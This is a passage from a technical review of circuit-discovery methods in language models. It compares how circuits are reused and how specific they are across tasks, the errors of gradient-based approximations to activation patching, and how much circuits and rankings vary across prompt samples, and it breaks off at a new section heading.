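### Reuse within a task

Li and Subramani tested how much the level of detail matters for the circuits that researchers extract from such rankings. They used five models: Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. They tested six tasks with 1,000 examples each: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They computed the scores with two gradient-based estimates of patching effects,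 EAP-IG and relevance patching. Relevance patching modifies how the gradients pass through the model.

For each example i, they kept the top 10% of units as that example's circuit, C_i. The task's shared circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the shared one:

reuse = (1/n) Σ |C_i ∩ S| / |C_i|.

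Suppose four examples have the circuits ABC, ABD, ACE and ABF. Units A, B and C each appear in at least two of these circuits, so they form the shared circuit. It covers all of the first example's circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 75%. If a unit had to appear in every example, only A would remain and reuse would be 33%.

In the latest version of the paper, median reuse with EAP-IG was 88.6% for components (heads and MLP blocks) and 3.9% for MLP neurons. The September 2026 version reported 90.7% and 2.5% with EAP-IG, and 61.1% and 3.7% with relevance patching. The gap between components and neurons is much larger than the changes between versions.

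High reuse does not show that a circuit carries out the task, because a component that scores highly on any text will also recur. Li and Subramani tracked reuse during the training of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter rule that a component must appear in 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and fell to 26% or less for most of the rest of the main training stage. The model's accuracy on addition, the colour questions and ARC stayed near chance during that stage, so the early overlap can hardly reflect a well-developed method for those tasks.

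### Damage from removing a circuit

Li and Subramani tested whether shared circuits matter by setting every unit in a shared circuit to zero and measuring accuracy on held-out examples. They compared the result with zeroing a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as accuracy with the random set zeroed minus accuracy with the circuit zeroed, divided by the model's original accuracy. If these accuracies are 70%, 30% and 80%, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.

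They also measured each task's specificity gap, which is the accuracy the task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average loss from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Circuit | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 |

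Removing a task's own component-level circuit does about as much damage to that task as removing another task's circuit. Neuron-level circuits are far more specific, even though only a small fraction of neurons recur. This is possible because the model has so many neurons that a small fraction can still be a large set. In Gemma-2-2B, the shared neuron circuits contain 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total. When their own circuits were removed, addition lost all of its accuracy, and the colour questions and ARC lost 55–72% of theirs. They lost 26–31% when other tasks' circuits were removed, so the neurons are not exclusive to one task.

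Replacing activity with its mean instead of zero gave specificity gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The difference between components and neurons therefore does not depend on zero ablation.

The necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG components is harder to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so a random set from outside the circuit can include only two and cannot match it exactly. Removing 24 MLP blocks would also probably disable the model on almost any task. Relevance patching selects far fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, which makes a fair control easier to build, and removing its component circuits does only slightly more damage than removing random sets.

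The averages also hide two tasks with necessity near zero, Boolean logic and IOI. The Gemma models start at only 57–64% accuracy on Boolean logic, where guessing would give about 50%, so they have little accuracy to lose. IOI is more informative because accuracy starts at 100%. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with learned features in Gemma-2-2B, removing the 256 features shared across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples.

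### How far shared MLP blocks explain the overlap

The two estimation methods often give different results for the same task. Their component scores have an average rank correlation of 0.36, and their circuits have an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap much more, with a Jaccard index of 0.56, so changing the method alters the selected components more than changing the task does.

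The circuits overlap little partly because the methods select different mixes of MLP blocks and attention heads. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG selects 21 MLP blocks and one head, while relevance patching selects four MLP blocks and 17 heads. These two circuits can share at most five components, which limits their Jaccard index to 0.13.

The same tendency to select MLP blocks forces EAP-IG circuits for different tasks to overlap. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. An earlier version of the paper noted this constraint. The observed values in the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical, although the tasks have little in common.

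The constraint is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Its addition circuit contains all 28 blocks and about 29 heads, and on average shares 26 components with another task's circuit. The paper's counts imply that about 18 of the 26 are MLP blocks, which the addition circuit shares automatically because it contains every block. The other eight or so are heads, more than the two or so expected by chance. Leaving out the MLP blocks reduces the Jaccard index from about 0.29 to 0.12.

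Li and Subramani looked more closely at the three heads that belong to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. From the last token, L4H10 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where heads commonly attend when they have nothing to retrieve. L15H18 sends 74% to the body of the prompt. In addition problems, 34% of its attention goes to the digits, and in IOI sentences 47% goes to the names. L9H21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt. Only L4H10 looks uninformative about the tasks.

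Overlap between tasks can also be evidence about how the model works. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and concluded that the model reuses the same components. Both tasks require copying a word from the prompt. But Li and Subramani found comparable overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious step in common. High overlap is therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm unless unrelated tasks overlap less.

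They also tested the components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits. Except for addition, removing these components did no more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. So subtracting one circuit from another is not a reliable way to find components specific to a task.

### What a list of nodes leaves out

Li and Subramani select nodes (components), and each selected node includes all its edges. Zeroing a head removes its output for every later component that reads it. A head that has a helpful effect on one later component and a harmful effect on another gets a single score for both effects.

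A list of nodes also does not show how its members are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In mediation, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the model's output directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching either component changes the model's output in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them, because only amplification has a direct connection from A to the model's output.

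Edges record the connections between components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) splits each edge into separate channels, so that two components can communicate in one way on some prompts and in another way on others. More detail makes exact agreement harder. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that grouping edges by the component they come from can merge many different sets of edges into one apparently faithful circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) finds that the overlap between circuits changes with the pruning threshold and the level of comparison. A Jaccard index for heads therefore can't be compared directly with one for edges.

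### Coarse and fine units

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units, such as the residual stream at each layer, then moving to finer ones and finally to paths. This saves computation, but a researcher who examines neurons only in high-scoring blocks would miss those in a block like X from the opening example, where the neurons' effects cancel.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches several levels at once, from whole blocks down to neurons, rather than in a fixed order. It argues that heads often mix unrelated functions and that many behaviours depend on a small share of a block's neurons. Li and Subramani's results fit this argument. They found that the component circuits for two tasks overlap but the neuron circuits barely do, and this would be explained if the tasks rely on different neurons in the same MLP block. However, the neuron-level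 lists contain no attention heads, so they differ from the component-level lists in more than their level of detail.

Learned features might combine specificity with better reuse, but the improvement so far is limited. In Gemma-2-2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with addition accounting for most of the difference. The specificity gaps were nearly the same, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy. Feature circuits had a clear advantage in size, reaching these results with about a tenth as many units. Using *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of a model's activations for locating the variables it uses.

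Selecting individual neurons rather than whole components also does not guarantee a circuit that works better alone. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared component-level and neuron-level IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, both selected with EAP-IG. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, both circuits fully reproduced the model's behaviour. When those activations were set to zero, the component-level circuit retained 0.35 of the behaviour and the neuron-level circuit 0.24. Both circuits kept about 70% of all units, so their full faithfulness in the easier, corrupted-prompt test is not very surprising.

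The best unit to rank depends on how the ranking will be used. Deleting heads to make a model smaller requires scores for whole heads, even if each head mixes several functions. Showing that two tasks use different mechanisms requires finer units, because both tasks can rely on the same MLP block whether or not they use the same mechanism within it. A list of neurons that changes from one example to the next is of limited use for a description meant to hold across a whole task.

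Li and Subramani suggest another way to make component rankings more specific, by selecting components that score higher on one task than on others. This would lower the rank of MLP blocks that score highly on every task. It might also lower the rank of L15H18, whose attention to digits in addition and to names in IOI suggests that it is useful in both.

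## Gradient approximations and the ranking errors they introduce

Exact patching requires too much compute for fine-grained units. It takes 32,491 runs per pair of prompts for the edges of GPT-2 small and about 602,000 for the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Gradient-based estimates take only a few runs in total, but their errors can change the ranking of components even when the prompts and all other choices stay the same.

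### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed the simplest of these estimates, attribution patching, in 2023. Let a be a component's activation in the run to be patched, and δ the change that the patch would make to it. M(a) is the output metric as a function of this activation, with the rest of the input fixed. Exact patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion around a gives

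M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, which gives the slope of the metric in each direction, H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), and Φ(δ) is everything of higher order. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ.

One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of components.

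The estimate is exact when M is linear between the two activations. Suppose that M(a) = a², with a = 0 on the corrupted prompt and a = 1 on the clean one. Exact patching gives an effect of 1 in both directions. The gradient estimate is 0 for denoising, because the slope at a = 0 is 0, and 2 for noising, because the slope at a = 1 is 2. With attribution patching, a disagreement between the two directions may therefore come from the approximation rather than from an interaction.

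Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. For an edge from component u to a later component v, the score is

score(u → v) = δ_u · ∇M(input of v),

where δ_u is the change in u's output and the gradient is taken at v's input. Each edge costs one extra dot product. In timings from *When Attribution Patching Lies*, EAP scored all the edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

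### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and patches often make large ones. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and its score for the first is 7 higher. The softmax, which turns scores into weights, gives the first token a weight of 0.999. A patch that lowers the difference by 10 reduces the weight to 0.047, a change of −0.952. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0009, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.009, about a hundredth of the true one. Saturation like this can put an important component near the bottom of a ranking.

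A component can have two large effects that nearly cancel. If it raises the metric by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through a later head, its exact score is 0.1. Overestimating the second effect by 5% would reduce the estimate to 0.005.

Several methods change how the gradient enters the score.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Main cost per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, EAP | The cost of exact patching | Two forward passes, one backward pass |
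| AtP* | Saturated attention and cancellation | About one backward pass per layer |
| Relevance patching | Slopes that hold only for tiny changes | The same as attribution patching |
| EAP-IG | Saturation at one end of the path | K forward and backward passes |
| Conductance-based EAP | Uneven movement along the path | The same as EAP-IG |
| Exact patching | None, since it measures the effect itself | One forward pass per component |

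AtP*, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes two changes. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights after the patch and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. In the saturation example, this gives the correct change of −0.952. For cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later head's layer gives the component in the cancellation example a score of 2 instead of about 0. Averaging makes such components less likely to be overlooked, but the result no longer estimates the example component's exact score of 0.1.

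Relevance patching uses the same formula as attribution patching but replaces some derivatives in the backward pass. For an activation function f with input z, for example, it passes back f(z)/z instead of f′(z). It also treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant.

EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients, samples the gradient at several points. It moves the model's input in K equal steps from the corrupted input x₀ to the clean input x₁, with x^k = x₀ + (k/K)(x₁ − x₀), and computes

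score = [a(x₁) − a(x₀)] · (1/K) Σ ∇M(x^k),

summed from k = 0 to K − 1. If the attention difference in the example falls from 7 to −3 in ten equal steps, the averaged gradient gives −0.93, close to the true −0.952.

Exact patching in both directions can distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate, but EAP-IG can't, because it moves all the components together. For an AND gate with output ab, the slope with respect to a is b. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, this slope averages ½, so a scores ½. For an OR gate with output a + b − ab, the slope is 1 − b, which also averages ½, so a gets the same score.

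Moving only one component at a time removes this problem, and with enough steps the integral equals the exact patching effect. But with ten steps, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes. This version therefore saves no time, but it is useful for checking other estimates.

### Conductance and the order of components

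EAP-IG gives every step along the path the same weight, even if the component's activation hardly moves during some steps and moves a lot during others. Wu and colleagues correct this with conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the movement in that step:

score = Σ ∇M(x^k) · [a(x^(k+1)) − a(x^k)].

Suppose a model's output is the sum of the outputs of two branches, and t runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean. Branch 1 has activation y = t² and outputs y². Branch 2 has activation t and outputs 0.8t.

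| Method | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0.8 | Branch 1 |
| Conductance | ∫ 2y dy = 1 | 0.8 | Branch 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 × ∫ 2t² dt = 2/3 | 0.8 | Branch 2 |

By the midpoint of the path, y has reached only 0.25, so three quarters of its change occurs in the second half, where the slope 2y is steeper. Integrated gradients weights both halves equally, so it underestimates branch 1 and reverses the ranking.

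Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always preserves their order, so a branch whose patching has a larger absolute effect also has a larger absolute conductance. This is because conductance multiplies the slope by the movement and adds up the results, which gives the total change in the branch's output however unevenly its activation moved. They also prove that integrated gradients can fail to preserve the order, using a counterexample much like the example above.

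Transformers only partly satisfy the condition because nonlinear later layers make the branches interact. For the output ab, conductance also gives each component a score of ½. Patching the edges outside a circuit also takes the model along a different path from the one used to score them. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one reason conductance does not consistently improve faithfulness.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

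*When Attribution Patching Lies* analyses the error of the first-order estimate directly. Subtracting the estimate from the Taylor expansion leaves

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), with |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6,

where L₃ limits how quickly the second derivatives change along the patch. Halving the patch cuts the Hessian term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth, so attribution patching should be more accurate for small changes in activity.

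The Hessian measures the curvature of everything from the component to the output, including the component itself. For neurons in three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the gradient estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

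The proposed correction adds the Hessian term to the estimate:

Δ̂_corrected = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Only the vector Hδ is needed, not the full Hessian H, which would be far too large to store. Differentiating the scalar ∇M(a)·δ gives Hδ with one more backward pass. This raised the time per prompt on Pythia-410M from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

For M(a) = a², the correction gives exactly 1 in both directions. It helps much less when attention is saturated, changing the estimate from −0.009 to −0.055 when the true effect is −0.952. A multi-step version divides the patch into K parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature for each, reducing the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

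The table gives the average error on the five strongest heads as a percentage of the range of exact scores. The last column gives this error for integrated gradients with one head changed at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
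| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Using several steps reduces the error again.

The errors of 41% and 64% that remain on factual recall are harder to explain, because integrated gradients for one head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Too few steps may not be the reason, since on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was about the same with 10 steps (17.3%) as with 35 (18.5%). Part of the error may come from a difference in how the estimate and the exact measurement carry out the patch, which no Taylor correction would remove.

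### The reliability score and selective correction

*When Attribution Patching Lies* divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that curvature could double it or cancel it. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged estimates were not off by that much. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest effects made the score much more accurate. Dividing by a tiny estimate can produce a high score even when the error is too small to matter.

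The paper uses this score in a three-stage procedure. It screens all components with attribution patching, flags those with a high reliability score, and applies the Hessian correction only to those. With a cutoff of 0.1 on IOI in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting every component while using a reported 28% of the computation.

Correcting only the flagged components may not save computation if the fix is the one-step correction. The reliability score already contains δᵀHδ, so a researcher who has calculated the score for every component has also calculated every correction. Flagging makes more sense if the fix is a method that needs more computation, such as several correction steps or exact patching.

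The low cost of the correction also depends on handling all components together. The appendix describes taking one product in which every component changes at once and reading off each component's share. For component i, that share is

½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

and only the term with j = i belongs to the effect of patching i alone. The others are interactions, the same problem that affects EAP-IG. Calculating each component's own term separately avoids them, but needs at least one extra backward pass per component, which is no cheaper than exact patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use random signs instead. They multiply each component's change by +1 or −1 at random, so the interaction terms average to zero over many draws. With few draws, those terms add noise.

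### How the errors affect the ranking

Smaller approximation errors do not necessarily produce a better ranking. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares attribution patching's ranking of all heads with the ranking from exact patching, before and after the one-step correction. The paper reports the quality of the top five as NDCG, which gives higher places more weight. Its values fit a version of NDCG that credits a place only if the head there is in exact patching's top five, so the number of correct heads can be calculated from them.

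| Model and task | Kendall's tau before | Kendall's tau after | Correct heads in top five before | Correct heads in top five after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.568 | 0.567 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 0.687 | 0.689 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 0.350 | 0.352 | 5 | 3 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 0.582 | 0.585 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.650 | 0.654 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 0.719 | 0.734 | 5 | 4 |
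| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.409 | not reported | 3 | not reported |

The correction barely changes tau. It improves the top five in one setting and makes it worse in three, most clearly on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the one-step correction overshoots. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the correction lowers the average error on the strongest heads but replaces one correct head with a wrong one.

These rankings use scores averaged over many prompts, and the estimated and exact rankings agree less on single prompts. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the averaged rankings have the same top five heads, but on a typical prompt the estimated and exact top fives share 70% of their heads. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, they share 47% on a typical prompt. An estimated top-five list is therefore much less reliable for one prompt than for the whole dataset.

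Attribution patching ranks L4H11 27th for IOI in GPT-2 small instead of 7th. The correction moves the head up to 12th and raises its estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, which closes about 40% of the gap to the exact score of 0.765. The reliability score is 1.32, well above the cutoff of 0.3.

In the L4H11 example, eight of the top ten heads by attribution patching are also in the exact top ten. But the NDCG score for the same model and task implies that all ten are correct. The NDCG calculation averages absolute scores over prompts. If the example averages signed scores instead, that could explain the discrepancy, and the size of the ranking error would depend on how the researcher averages.

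A method designed to find faithful circuits can be worse at ranking individual heads. GIM, which changes the backward pass through the softmax, had larger errors than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. The paper's results for AtP* are harder to use because there is no official implementation, and the paper's own version, as described, does not block one layer at a time, unlike the original.

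### Heads and MLP blocks

The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the kind of component. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 5.4% for attention heads but 45.6% for the outputs of whole MLP blocks. For the same neurons, the error can depend on where the researcher patches them. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neuron values before the activation function and 4.3% after it. For learned features in GPT-2 small, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9996 or higher with exact patching.

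*Matryoshka attribution* found a similar split when it compared whole rankings. Its method learns the order of components by training. At each step, it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components active, patches the others and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. It therefore scores components by how well they work together, while attribution patching estimates the effect of each one alone.

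Across the MIB benchmark tasks, the learned rankings differed from those of weaker gradient methods for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. Exact patching gave rankings similar to the learned ones, so the gradient methods seem to cause this difference, rather than whether components are scored alone or together. The large errors for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this, although they come from a different model.

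The learned rankings also agree with earlier work on some attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads L15H13 and L16H21, which previous research on arithmetic had identified, rank highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. Claims about individual heads are therefore easier to defend from an estimated ranking than claims about whether heads or MLP blocks matter more. Disagreement about MLP blocks may explain part of the low correlation between EAP-IG and relevance patching in Li and Subramani's study.

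### Shortlists and final ranks

If an estimate is used only to shortlist components for exact patching, the shortlist must include the important ones, but their order doesn't matter. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top 20 heads by attribution patching include 19 of the top 20 by exact patching, and the missing one, L4H11, is 27th. Patching the first 27 heads exactly would therefore recover the whole top 20 in the right order, with 27 runs per pair of prompts instead of 144.

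Nobody knows in advance that 27 is enough. Zhang and colleagues measured how many exact checks, starting with the largest estimates, would bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, subject-verb agreement needed 32 checks per layer, IOI needed 2,416, and factual recall needed 5,664, or 40% of the layer. A shortlist long enough for one task may be far too short for another if the aim is to get all the scores right. Finding the strongest neurons is much easier, and the study recovered nearly all of the top ten with 256 checks per layer.

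Checking only the highest estimates also reveals little about the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the estimates for unchecked neurons by adding the median error of the checked ones, but this made the scores worse in eight of nine settings. Checking a small sample from the whole range of estimates worked better. On Gemma-2-9B, using part of the budget for such a sample reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all of it on the largest estimates.

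That improvement does little for the ranking because the method adds the same number to every unchecked estimate, which leaves their signed order unchanged. The method can change only their order by absolute value and their positions relative to the checked neurons. The sample can still help check the ranking, because if it includes a neuron with a low estimate and a large exact effect, the shortlist has probably missed others.

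Using more prompts does not remove these errors either, because they tend to recur across prompts. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error on one set of prompts closely predicted its error on another.

Researchers can use this regularity by measuring the errors on a few prompts and subtracting them from later averages. For factual recall in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of the average head scores by 75% to 79%. In one of these models, however, it increased the error on IOI by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that how they chose which heads to measure biased the correction. They also found no clear improvement in identifying the ten strongest heads.

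Ranking components requires more accurate estimates than shortlisting them. The order of two components is reliable only if the gap between their estimates is larger than their combined errors. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error for the five strongest heads was 18% of the full range of scores, so neighbouring heads can easily change places. A claim that one head matters more than another should therefore rest on exact scores for both. For components below the shortlist, the estimates can indicate that a component probably has little effect, but not whether it ranks 60th or 90th.

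## Variation across prompts, samples and templates

Suppose two attention heads have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95 on a task, and a researcher estimates both by exact patching on 100 prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of each head's effect is half its mean, so the two estimates have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.0475. If these errors are independent, the difference between the heads has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.0475²) = 0.069, which is more than the true difference of 0.05. About 23% of such samples would give the wrong order. The researcher would need about 760 prompts for the true difference to be twice its standard error.

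The errors are usually not independent, because researchers patch both heads on the same prompts. On a prompt with a large gap between the clean and corrupted runs, both heads tend to have large effects. A researcher can use this by subtracting one head's effect from the other's on each prompt and then averaging the differences. If the heads' effects have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation r, the standard deviation of the difference is

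σ_diff = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

With r = 0.9, this is 0.22 instead of 0.69, and about 77 prompts are enough. The comparison needs no extra patching, only the scores for each prompt. It can also show that a pair is harder to order than the separate error bars suggest. If one head scores higher on the prompts where the other scores lower, so that r = −0.5, the researcher needs about 1,140 prompts.

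### How much scores vary between prompts

A coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5 is realistic for exact scores in GPT-2 small, but Méloux and colleagues found values above 1 when they estimated edge scores with edge attribution patching (EAP). Doubling the CV quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision. The EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact scores, but their means were proportionally smaller still. Saturation could cause this if it reduces the gradient almost to zero on some prompts but not others.

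Prompts also differ in how evenly their scores are spread over the edges. Wu and colleagues found that on prompts with a larger gap between the clean and corrupted runs, the strongest edges contribute much more and the weak ones only slightly more. The top of the ranking therefore stands out less on prompts with a small gap.

Small gaps also make faithfulness scores for single prompts hard to interpret. For one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges reproduced the model's behaviour with a relative error of 0.27, but the error rose to about 80 as Wu and colleagues added more edges. Errors this large mostly come from dividing by a gap close to zero, which also affects importance scores normalised prompt by prompt. Without the division, the error tends to be larger on prompts with large gaps. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme values indicate little about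 the circuit's quality, and recommend summing over prompts before dividing.

### Resampling and rewording the prompts

Bootstrapping draws prompts with replacement, so a resampled set of 100 contains only about 63 different prompts, about 26 of them at least twice. An unusual prompt may appear three times in one set and be absent from the next, which makes the bootstrap a hard test for a circuit that depends on a few such prompts.

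Méloux and colleagues compared 100 bootstrap resamples with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each dataset and averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
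| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect score for the agreement task in GPT-2 small is trivial because that circuit has only one edge. Without the agreement task, which has no paraphrase results, the three means are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

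Many of the other circuits are also very small. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit from the full dataset has seven edges, so replacing two of them reduces the Jaccard index to 5/9, or 0.56. In the bootstrap results for this model and task, the index also varies widely across pairs of circuits, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

Repeated prompts probably do not explain the whole difference between the bootstrap and the new datasets. A simple average varies about as much across bootstrap sets as across new sets of the same size. The prompts also came from different sources, since the bootstrap resampled an existing dataset and a generator produced the new ones, and the two sources gave circuits of very different quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new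 datasets. The error was already 65% on the existing dataset before resampling, so repeated prompts did not cause it. On greater-than, the errors were similar for both sources (21% and 24%) but the Jaccard index still differed, so circuit quality does not fully explain the difference either.

Rankings of heads can need far fewer prompts. Tan and colleagues report that their ranking of heads in Qwen3-1.7B was already stable with about six samples, apart from noise in individual ranks. Few heads in that model have large effects, so a few samples are enough to identify them. A circuit chosen from tens of thousands of edges is more likely to have many edges close to the cutoff, where a small error can replace one edge with another.

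### Same template, new prompts

Wu and colleagues measured resampling variation separately for each template. They started with about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four samples of 1,000, without repeating prompts within a sample. They found a circuit for each sample and compared all six pairs of circuits. They tested IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

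Circuits based on conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step, overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG. Both methods used the same data and the same procedure for selecting edges, so the gain came from the scoring rule. Some of the apparent sampling variation in EAP-IG circuits can therefore be avoided without more prompts. The error bars need some caution because the six pairs compared come from only four samples and so are not independent.

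### Edges that change sign

An edge's score can also change sign between samples, so that the edge appears to help the model in one sample and hurt it in another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, calculated EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of the same task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

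These figures leave out edges whose average score was within 0.000001 of zero, but many of the rest may still be weak. An edge whose mean is two standard errors from zero has about a 20% chance of changing sign at least once in 10 samples, compared with about 0.03% at four standard errors. The reported percentages alone therefore do not show that the strongest edges are unstable.

Nikankin and colleagues tried to improve circuits by removing edges whose scores didn't have a consistent sign. They resampled the data 10 times, calculated a 95% confidence interval for each edge's score, and kept the edge only if the whole interval was on one side of a threshold. They evaluated the circuits with two measures from the MIB benchmark. One measures how well the circuit captures edges that help the model perform the task, and the other measures how closely the circuit matches the full model's behaviour,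 including the parts that hurt performance.

On the validation data, filtering improved the first measure in all six combinations of model and task, but made the second worse in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, the distance from the full model's behaviour increased from 0.025 to 0.285. The experiments on the test data combined the filter with a new way of selecting edges, and the first measure improved in four of six cases. Filtering therefore helps find edges that reliably support the right answer, but it can remove edges that a faithful copy of the model needs, because an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may be a real part of the model's computation.

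The filter is also more lenient than a 95% confidence interval should be. Nikankin and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the bootstrap means by √10, but that standard deviation already estimates the standard error, so their interval is too narrow. With a threshold of zero, an edge passes if its mean is only 0.62 standard errors from zero, and an edge at that distance would have the opposite sign in about 27% of samples. More bootstrap runs would narrow the interval further without adding any data.

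### Circuits that depend on the template

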